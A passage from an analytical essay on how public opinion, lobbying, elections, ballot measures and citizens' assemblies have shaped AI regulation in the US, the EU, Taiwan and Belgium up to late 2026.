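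New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost the same clause through a less visible process. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. New York's governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsors and the legislative leaders, who pass the agreed changes afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes her position to aggressive pressure from technology companies and other interested parties.

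Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks California's law. The original had forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final version replaced the ban with disclosure duties and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. New York went further than California in one respect by letting a new office in its Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

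Public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next, because Californians had not become keener on regulation in between. The second bill was weaker, and the companies opposed it less strongly. Voters in both states got a law in the direction most of them favoured. But the two governors settled how far it went after hearing mainly from people with a professional interest, and they would have faced no voter anger over details such as a chapter amendment.

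### The fight over who may regulate

State AI laws have little effect if Congress blocks their enforcement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

The moratorium came much closer to surviving than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove it that July suggests. Two days earlier, the outcome had depended on a bargain between two Republicans, Ted Cruz, who wanted the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn, who had doubts. They agreed on a shorter version with exemptions. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after announcing it, and the moratorium collapsed. Once it had no chance, even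 Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn said she worried that companies would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She represents Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Frontier safety laws survived partly because the moratorium also covered laws like Tennessee's.

Polls that summer showed majorities of about three to one against the moratorium, so the result matched public opinion. It is doubtful that public opinion caused the result, however, because the state officials and child-safety groups who had organised against the moratorium would probably have fought just as hard if the public had been evenly divided.

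The moratorium's supporters tried other routes. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that after California enacted SB 53, a software industry association said Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework". An attempt to add preemption to a military spending bill failed in December 2025. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to win in court or attach conditions to federal money. Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the November 2026 elections.

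### The European Union

Europe's AI Act gives public officials more power over frontier models than any American law does. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, and French and German start-ups lobbied for the same thing. The binding duties survived, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

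The legislators evidently noticed ChatGPT, but there is little sign that their voters asked for anything specific. The governments that tried to weaken the rules seem to have faced no political consequences at home.

In November 2025, after companies and several governments had asked for more time, the Commission proposed to amend the Act in the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. This ban was not in the original proposal and has applied since 2 December 2026. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused widespread outrage by producing sexualised images of women and children.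 The amendment therefore addressed something the public was angry about, while also giving companies a delay that few voters noticed.

| Measure | What happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Never law |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, final version March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
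| US moratorium on state AI laws | Senate removed it, July 2025 | Not law, though an executive order pursues a similar aim |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024, amended July 2026 | Duties on general-purpose models apply, most high-risk duties postponed |

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Elections are supposed to hold the people who make these bargains accountable. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. During the campaign, AI companies and their critics spent heavily through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

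The largest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook overriding state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its biggest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. On the other side, Public First wanted stronger safeguards and drew much of its money from Anthropic. Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors funded a third camp, which attacked candidates friendly to the industry. Gage (2026) calls this camp AI populists in *The AI Factions*.

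Gage puts industry-side spending at $27.9 million and the combined spending of the safety and populist groups at $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million. On either count, the groups asking for regulation were no longer poorly funded compared with industry, which weakens the view that business always has more money to spend. But Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, so the contest was in large part between one AI company's money and that of another company's president and investors. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes it in those terms.

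The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, together nearly 30 per cent of Stan's (2026) total for 68 seats. Legislators in other states might conclude that writing a frontier AI law is politically dangerous. Deterrence was part of the plan, as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes industry groups that aimed to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending didn't produce a nominee who opposed such laws.

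Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, did better. He won the San Francisco seat Pelosi was giving up, with support from Public First.

Leading the Future did worse in November. Gage lists three competitive general-election races that it entered, for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and it lost all three. In South Carolina it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost.

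These records provide very little evidence about AI. The 11 targets were ten people, because both populist groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of those nine had an 85 per cent chance of losing without the groups' attacks, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23 per cent of the time. A national swing affects every race at once, so the true chance was higher. Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, is the only target whose defeat can't be explained by the swing against Republicans.

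Political groups can also inflate their win rates by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, could advertise a success rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. AI groups spread money over safe seats too. That money isn't necessarily wasted, since members may still remember who contributed, but it isn't evidence of what voters think.

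### Did AI move votes?

Polls from the last weeks of the campaign suggested that very few people were voting mainly on AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than half a per cent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and that 3 per cent in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1 per cent, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

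The exit polls seem to contradict this. NBC's found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites the exit polls as evidence that the issue mattered. The gap is mostly due to the difference between choosing a single issue and rating each issue separately. But calling an issue a factor also doesn't show that it influenced the vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor in a vote she would have cast anyway.

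CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most people who identified as Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue appears to have changed few of their votes.

Two other pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, and neither is strong. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. Democrats could have had much of that lead on almost any subject because the president was unpopular. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who advertised about data centres did worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that the ads drew no contrast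 because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates may also have turned to these ads in the districts that were hardest to win, which would make the ads look harmful even if they helped.

The Texas governor's race shows how difficult it is to infer voters' views on data centres from a single result. Governor Greg Abbott had paused data-centre construction during his campaign, but he still lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Texas voters may have thought Abbott insincere, or they might have voted him out regardless of data centres.

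*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The evidence seems to support this, though these polls could miss small effects. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about assembling groups of intense voters, even small ones, and 1 per cent of the electorate can settle a very close race if nearly all of it switches the same way. Nobody has shown that this happened anywhere in 2026.

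Politicians behaved as though AI might matter to voters. Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). This is what Mansbridge calls anticipatory representation, and a candidate's guess about voters can influence a law even if the guess is wrong.

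The election most clearly affected who will write the next law. Hashim expects a federal bill in early 2027 that would make testing compulsory, require approval for the most powerful models and preempt fewer state laws than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), also expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with the 56 seats Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need four Republican votes and President Trump's signature. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that very different kinds of Democrat won. Hardly any of them won because of a position on model testing, so they can't claim that voters chose one.

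### What a vote on a building site can decide

Ballot measures removed that ambiguity, at least for the land in question. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them (Reason counts 39). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) takes the tally of 40 from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

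The measures varied. Alhambra, California, banned data centres with about 82 per cent of the vote. Three communities in Maine approved six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a local vote on any project that covers more than 50 acres, needs at least 20 megawatts of electricity or uses 500,000 gallons of water a day. Several of the questions in Illinois were advisory, so officials may ignore the results.

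*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens started more than half of the measures by petition. In that respect, the measures do better on Dahl's criterion of agenda control than any of the laws on frontier models. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Mills's panel that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much the same way.

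Opinion plainly mattered here, because the votes were the decision, but it is less clear what the opinion was about. Suppose that Ruth, the invented pharmacist, and her neighbour both vote to ban data centres from their town. The neighbour wants to prevent noise and protect the water supply, while Ruth wants AI to slow down. If the developer then builds 30 miles away, the neighbour gets what he wanted, but Ruth doesn't, because the next model still finishes training on the same day. The ballot didn't record their reasons, so anyone who counts the result as a vote on frontier AI is also counting the neighbour's vote.

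The places that voted weren't typical either. The United States has more than 35,000 city, town and township governments, and only about one in a thousand held such a vote, generally because somebody wanted to build there or residents feared somebody would. Statewide opinion may well be similar. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, though that poll, like the local votes, was about construction.

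Some voters seem to have had AI itself in mind. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel that people felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. This resembles the wish for human control that large majorities express in surveys. But a legislator can't infer from that feeling whether to require audits, and Mamo was wary of reading the local votes as a national mandate.

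Enough local bans could still constrain frontier developers, much as a national moratorium would. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. The warning concerned further action after the election, and companies can also build in other countries. If the bans did slow AI down, they would affect companies regardless of how carefully those companies test their models.

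California came closest to a statewide vote on AI. On 1 December 2025 a citizen named Alexander Oldham filed two initiatives to create state bodies that would oversee AI. Each needed 546,651 valid signatures. The first was cleared for signature gathering on 5 February and withdrawn three weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The second was withdrawn on the same day as the first, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

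OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had the means to get much further. Each had planned its own initiative on children's use of chatbots, and under both texts the one with more votes would prevail. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some kinds of AI for children. The two merged their proposals in January 2026, so voters would no longer choose between a weak measure and a strong one. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, objecting that it would limit families' ability to sue and let the company write its own rules. California introduced the initiative process in 1911 so that voters could get around a legislature captured by special interests. Gathering signatures across a state of 39 million people costs millions of dollars, so an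 AI company can now use the process more easily than most of the citizens it was meant for.

### Ten thousand comments and a thousand experts

A consultation requires much less of people than an initiative does, since anyone can respond in an hour or so. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 in about five weeks. Most came from individuals, many of them artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work without permission. Companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups sent longer submissions with specific requests.

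The plan, published that July, didn't mention copyright. The day it was released, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book that a model learned from. Organised respondents got more of what they wanted. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws, and the plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. Anthropic had asked the government to test models for national-security risks, and the plan assigned that work to a federal centre. The plan also endorsed openly released models, as their supporters had hoped.

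None of this proves that the submissions changed anything, because the administration may have already planned to do these things. An order from Trump in January had set the plan's purpose as securing American dominance in AI, so people who wanted slower development were being asked how best to speed it up. A court can strike down an American agency's binding rule if the agency ignored important objections, but the Action Plan was a statement of policy, so the White House had no legal duty to answer comments.

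The European Union's consultation on its code of practice for general-purpose AI was smaller and had more effect. The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and the code describes how a company can meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and copyright holders commented on three drafts between November 2024 and the spring of 2025. The final version appeared in July 2025.

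The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. By the third draft, it had moved to a list of risks they could consider. Civil society groups protested. Under the final code, developers should look for risks to fundamental rights, but they must assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore gave researchers worried about catastrophic risks most of what they wanted, and more than it gave campaigners against discrimination.

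Access was unequal as well. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in 2025 that the drafters had held separate workshops with the companies that build the models. Most other participants could send written comments and vote online for the questions they wanted answered. One argument for the separate workshops was that the companies know what is technically feasible and could refuse to sign. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

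Ordinary citizens are unlikely to have noticed any of these drafts. On Schmidt's criteria, the code did fairly well on transparency and openness but badly on inclusiveness. Ten times as many people responded to the American consultation, but it had less visible effect, since there was no published draft for them to change and nobody had to explain why their views were rejected.

### What needed an audience

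Several of these mechanisms worked with little public attention. California and New York passed their laws, Europe wrote binding duties for frontier models, and the Senate stopped the moratorium when about one voter in a hundred ranked AI as their top issue. In each case a legislator or official had a text ready, organised groups cared about it, and somebody eventually had to approve or reject it. Low salience didn't prevent regulation, but it seems to have affected how strict the regulation was, because a governor who dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models angered advocates but not voters. Europe is a partial exception, since its binding duties survived the opposition of three large governments.

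The measures that needed wide public attention dealt with harms people could see. More than half of the data-centre measures began with residents' petitions, and it took a scandal to put the ban on fake nude pictures into the Digital Omnibus. These decisions came faster than those that drew little public attention, and they conceded less to the companies. They also stayed close to what had angered people, and public anger has not yet produced a rule about how a company trains or tests a model.

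Congressional elections fall between the two. They could change who controls the committees without AI being salient, but because it was not salient, the winners did not learn what voters wanted from a testing law. The members who negotiate one in 2027 will be free to decide most of the details, and this time both Leading the Future and Public First say they will still be active at the next election.

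## What have citizens' assemblies on AI produced, and do other citizens accept them?

The members of Congress who negotiate a testing law in 2027 would need a mini-public to find out what ordinary people would want from the law after studying the subject. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and give a judgment. Public bodies and campaign groups have run several on AI since 2023. Political scientists have tested how other citizens react when they hear that a mini-public took part in a decision.

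### From 16,200 letters to 60 people

Mini-publics vary greatly in size and duration. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes citizens' councils that often have 15 members and meet for a day or two. A national citizens' assembly may have 100 or more members and meet over several months.

While chairing the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, Belgium asked 60 Belgians for their views on AI. In January, according to the Belgian presidency's report *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to people drawn at random from a database of three million, in proportion to each province's population. They sent half the invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who tend to volunteer less often. A third went to people aged 16 to 24, many of whom were about to vote in their first European election.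 Of those invited, 1,170 people (7.2 per cent) signed up.

The organisers then held a second lottery among these volunteers, using stratified sortition. They grouped the volunteers by traits such as age and region, and drew enough names from each group to match its share of the population. To make attending easier, they offered €320, child care, interpreters and hotel rooms for people who lived far away. All 60 members came to the first weekend, and only three dropped out later.

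The panel met for three weekends in Brussels. Its members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, questioned experts and chose the themes they wanted to discuss. On the second weekend they moved between small facilitated groups and worked out which effects of AI they would welcome and which they wanted to avoid. On the last weekend new experts criticised their draft. The members revised it and voted on each of its nine messages, all of which passed almost unanimously. One man abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had had little chance to influence the debate.

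### Who says yes to the letter?

The 7 per cent response rate matters because people who already follow a subject are more likely to give up three weekends for it, so those who accepted probably differ from those who did not.

Suppose one person in five follows AI closely, and 18 per cent of these close followers accept the invitation, compared with 4.5 per cent of everyone else. Of 16,200 letters, 3,240 go to close followers, and about 583 of them accept. The other 12,960 letters also produce about 583 volunteers. The total is 1,166, almost exactly the Belgian figure, but half of these volunteers follow AI closely, compared with a fifth of the public. If the organisers draw 60 of them, balanced by age, sex, region and education, about 30 will be close followers, compared with 12 on a panel that mirrored the public. People who don't follow AI closely, such as Ruth, the invented pharmacist,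 will be underrepresented.

Balancing the second lottery corrects only for the traits that organisers ask about, but these can include opinions. Britain's 2020 climate assembly balanced its members by how worried they were about climate change, and an AI assembly could do the same with opinions on whether AI is developing too fast.

The Belgian panel came fairly close to its targets on the traits it did balance. People with higher education made up 47 per cent of the panel, against a target of 41, and people who had not gone beyond lower secondary school made up 17 per cent, against 22. Chance alone could produce larger gaps, since even if everyone accepted, a simple random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a result near 50 per cent. A narrow vote in such a panel is therefore a poor estimate of how the whole country would vote after studying the issue.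 Defenders of mini-publics reply that good discussion needs every main point of view, but not in exact proportion. That reply is reasonable if the panel's job is to find good arguments, but weaker if politicians quote its votes as the will of the people.

### Deliberative polls and what changed in Taiwan

A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, is designed to measure changes in opinion. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants answer in private and don't have to agree on anything or write a report. Deliberative polls usually involve more people than citizens' assemblies but take much less of each person's time.

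Taiwan held one on AI on 23 March 2024. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, 447 people met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI against false information and deepfakes. They spent an afternoon in 44 groups, with software sharing out the speaking time. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports how their answers changed:

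| Statement | Agreed before (%) | Agreed after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2 | 76.5 |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1 | 34.9 |
| Government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until they pass a review | 90.4 | 83.5 |
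| Platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1 | 55.6 |

Participants came to see more good and more harm in AI. After an afternoon's discussion, their support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, from 83 per cent to a narrow majority, perhaps because someone pointed out that disclosure could help people evade a platform's filters. An ordinary poll would have recorded only the initial level of support. Support for suspending faulty systems held up much better.

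The poll was less useful on its opening question, whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3 per cent said that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 per cent said that the government should, so at least 71 per cent must have agreed with both. Participants rated each statement but never had to choose between them, a weakness shared by many ordinary polls about AI.

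Recruitment was a bigger problem. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one per hundred messages. About 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or higher, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults. The ministry weighted the results by age, sex and region, which does little to correct for education. It also had no comparison group that answered both surveys without deliberating, so it could not separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of taking the same survey twice.

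The government did follow up. In April, large technology companies told the ministry they were open to submitting their language models to its new AI evaluation centre. The ministry also connected the results with a draft anti-fraud law, passed that July, requiring advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. It said the draft was in line with public expectations, so the deliberation may have supported a decision the cabinet had already made.

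### What the panels discussed

Most of the exercises so far have dealt with uses of AI that people meet at work, online or at the doctor's.

| Exercise | Members | Length | Subject | Frontier or everyday AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 12 planned | One week | Governance of AI | Both |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | AI's future in the EU | Mostly everyday |
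| Taiwanese deliberative poll, 2024 | 447 | One afternoon | False information on platforms | Everyday |
| Irish citizens' jury, 2024 | 24 | Met from September to December | AI in health care | Everyday |
| French-speaking Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Held in November | Regulating and supporting AI | Mostly everyday |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 40 | Three weekends | A county government's use of AI | Everyday |

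The British panel came closest to frontier AI because it ran alongside the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The campaign group Connected by Data organised it. The group's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) explains that the Sortition Foundation would select the members, who would attend public events around the summit and then give their verdict. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that involved citizens. No minister had agreed to respond, and the panel presented the recommendation on 3 November, too late to influence the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had published two days earlier.

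The Belgian panel spent most of its time on jobs, schools, copyright, health care and the environment, but some of its messages concerned the companies that build frontier models. It warned that a few firms, most of them outside Europe, held so much power over AI's development that they could endanger democracy. It wanted the EU to be able to force a company to withdraw a system that broke European rules. It also called for global agreements that willing countries could sign first and others could join later, as with the treaty banning landmines. The members accepted that such agreements might slow Europe down while other powers carried on.

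Members of the Belgian panel could not say how strictly a regulator should test a model. The organisers had left out explanations of how AI works, and they asked for a "vision" rather than recommendations because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. One of the panel's more specific points concerned the EU's AI Act. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) notes that members were surprised to learn that the Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and wanted them classed as high risk. Press Club's *EU Belgian Presidency*, a press release from the presidency, acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the content of the Act. It was too late to change the Act, because the Council had given it final approval four days before the panel presented its report.

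Officials received the report politely. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said that its messages should inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 and could inform the country's own positions. A vice-president of the European Commission said at the closing event that nobody should be left behind, according to AGE Platform, a network of older people's organisations. The strategic agenda appeared a month later and listed AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity. The panel's influence on this is impossible to detect, because governments and companies had wanted the same thing.

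Taiwan's earlier exercise was less formal. In 2023 the digital ministry joined Alignment Assemblies, a project with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. According to National Chengchi University, the ministry held workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. It published the results as *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. One of the main concerns was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. The ministry had invited experts as well as members of the public, so the workshops were closer to a consultation than to a mini-public.

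The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people per round, from dozens of countries, answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. In one 2025 round, about a third said they had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Repeated rounds can track opinion across more countries than a single assembly could cover. But participants don't meet for days, question witnesses or work out a shared position, so the results are more like those of an unusually open survey.

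More recent mini-publics have mostly covered narrower subjects. The Irish jury, organised by a platform for patient organisations, science and industry, called for strong legislation on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combined 20 proposals from the assembly with a survey of 734 residents. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, reports that people used AI heavily despite serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 of more than 50 proposals on how the county should use AI, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can act on such advice itself, but it has no power over how a company trains a model.

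### Does a mini-public make losing easier to accept?

Hardly anyone attends a mini-public, so its effect on perceived legitimacy depends on people who only hear about it. Those who dislike the final decision are the hardest to satisfy. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) tested how such people react in *Scaling Up*, a study of 1,309 Irish adults.

The participants first said whether they wanted Ireland to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then read an invented account of how the country decided, and the decision always went against them. A third read that no mini-public had been involved. Another third read that a mini-public had opposed their view and that the final decision followed its advice. The rest read that the mini-public had taken their side but had been overruled. In half of the accounts parliament made the final decision, and in the other half voters made it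 in a referendum. Participants then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result. The average ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model, on scales from 0 to 10, were:

| Who made the final decision | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, with no mini-public | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, following a mini-public | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament, overruling a mini-public | 5.0 | 5.6 |
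| Referendum, with no mini-public | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, following a mini-public | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum, overruling a mini-public | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Averaged across decisions made by parliament and by referendum, a mini-public whose advice matched the outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points, or 37 per cent of a standard deviation, and acceptance by 0.58 points, or 22 per cent. A mini-public whose advice did not match the outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points and had no clear effect on acceptance. Holding a referendum had a larger effect than either, adding 1.49 points to perceived fairness and 1.17 to acceptance. Losers evidently minded less when fellow citizens had made the decision, and minded least when all citizens could have taken part.

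Nobody in this experiment got the outcome they wanted, so it can't show how much getting it matters. In other experiments, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended more on whether they liked it than on how officials had reached it. But *Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reports twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, and in all twelve, participants rated a participatory process as fairer than a decision by representatives alone, even when the outcome went against them. A developer that wanted a safety threshold of 80 would still dislike a threshold of 60, but might find it harder to call the process unfair if citizens had taken part in it.

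The gains in the Irish results came mainly from people with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging for AI because many Americans trust neither party to handle it. The gains were also no larger among people who considered basic income an important issue, so low salience might not stop a mini-public from making an AI law more acceptable, provided people know that the mini-public took place.

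In an experiment, all the participants know about the panel because the researchers tell them. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. If one person in ten hears about a panel and the government follows its advice, a gain of 0.96 points among those who know averages about 0.1 points across the whole population. Even this estimate assumes that people respond to a short news item as they do to a carefully written account.

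People also care who takes part. When Irish residents in another experiment were told that a mini-public overrepresented people with the opposite view to theirs by 5 percentage points, the gain in perceived legitimacy fell by about half. At 20 points, the gain disappeared. Overrepresenting university graduates by 5 points also had a noticeable effect, and the Belgian panel overrepresented people with higher education by 6 points. Taiwan's ministry rightly reported its participants' education levels, but these would have given readers a reason to discount the results.

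### Letting everyone vote afterwards

A referendum lets people who have never heard of a citizens' assembly reject its advice. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to choose an electoral system. They studied the subject for most of the year and voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported their choice, short of the 60 per cent the government had required.

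Many voters still hadn't heard of the assembly by then, and those who had were more likely to support its proposal. As an invented example, suppose half the voters knew of it and 65 per cent of them supported the new system, while the other half split evenly. Total support would be 57.5 per cent, close to the real result. If two-thirds had known, and the extra people had voted like those who already knew, support would have reached 60 per cent. Publicity could therefore affect the result, though people who follow the news may differ in other ways. When the province put the same system to a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent.

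Ireland's assemblies received more attention. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended letting parliament legalise abortion, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in 2018. Even so, according to a survey that Germann and colleagues cite, about a third of Irish voters had not heard of the second assembly, and only about half could identify basic features such as the random selection of its members.

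Irish voters have also rejected proposals that followed assemblies. The Convention recommended a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, and 73 per cent voted against it on the same day that they approved same-sex marriage. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the wording the assembly wanted. These defeats make the successes more convincing, because voters clearly did not defer to every assembly recommendation. Lafont's objection to blind deference is much weaker when the whole public makes the final decision.

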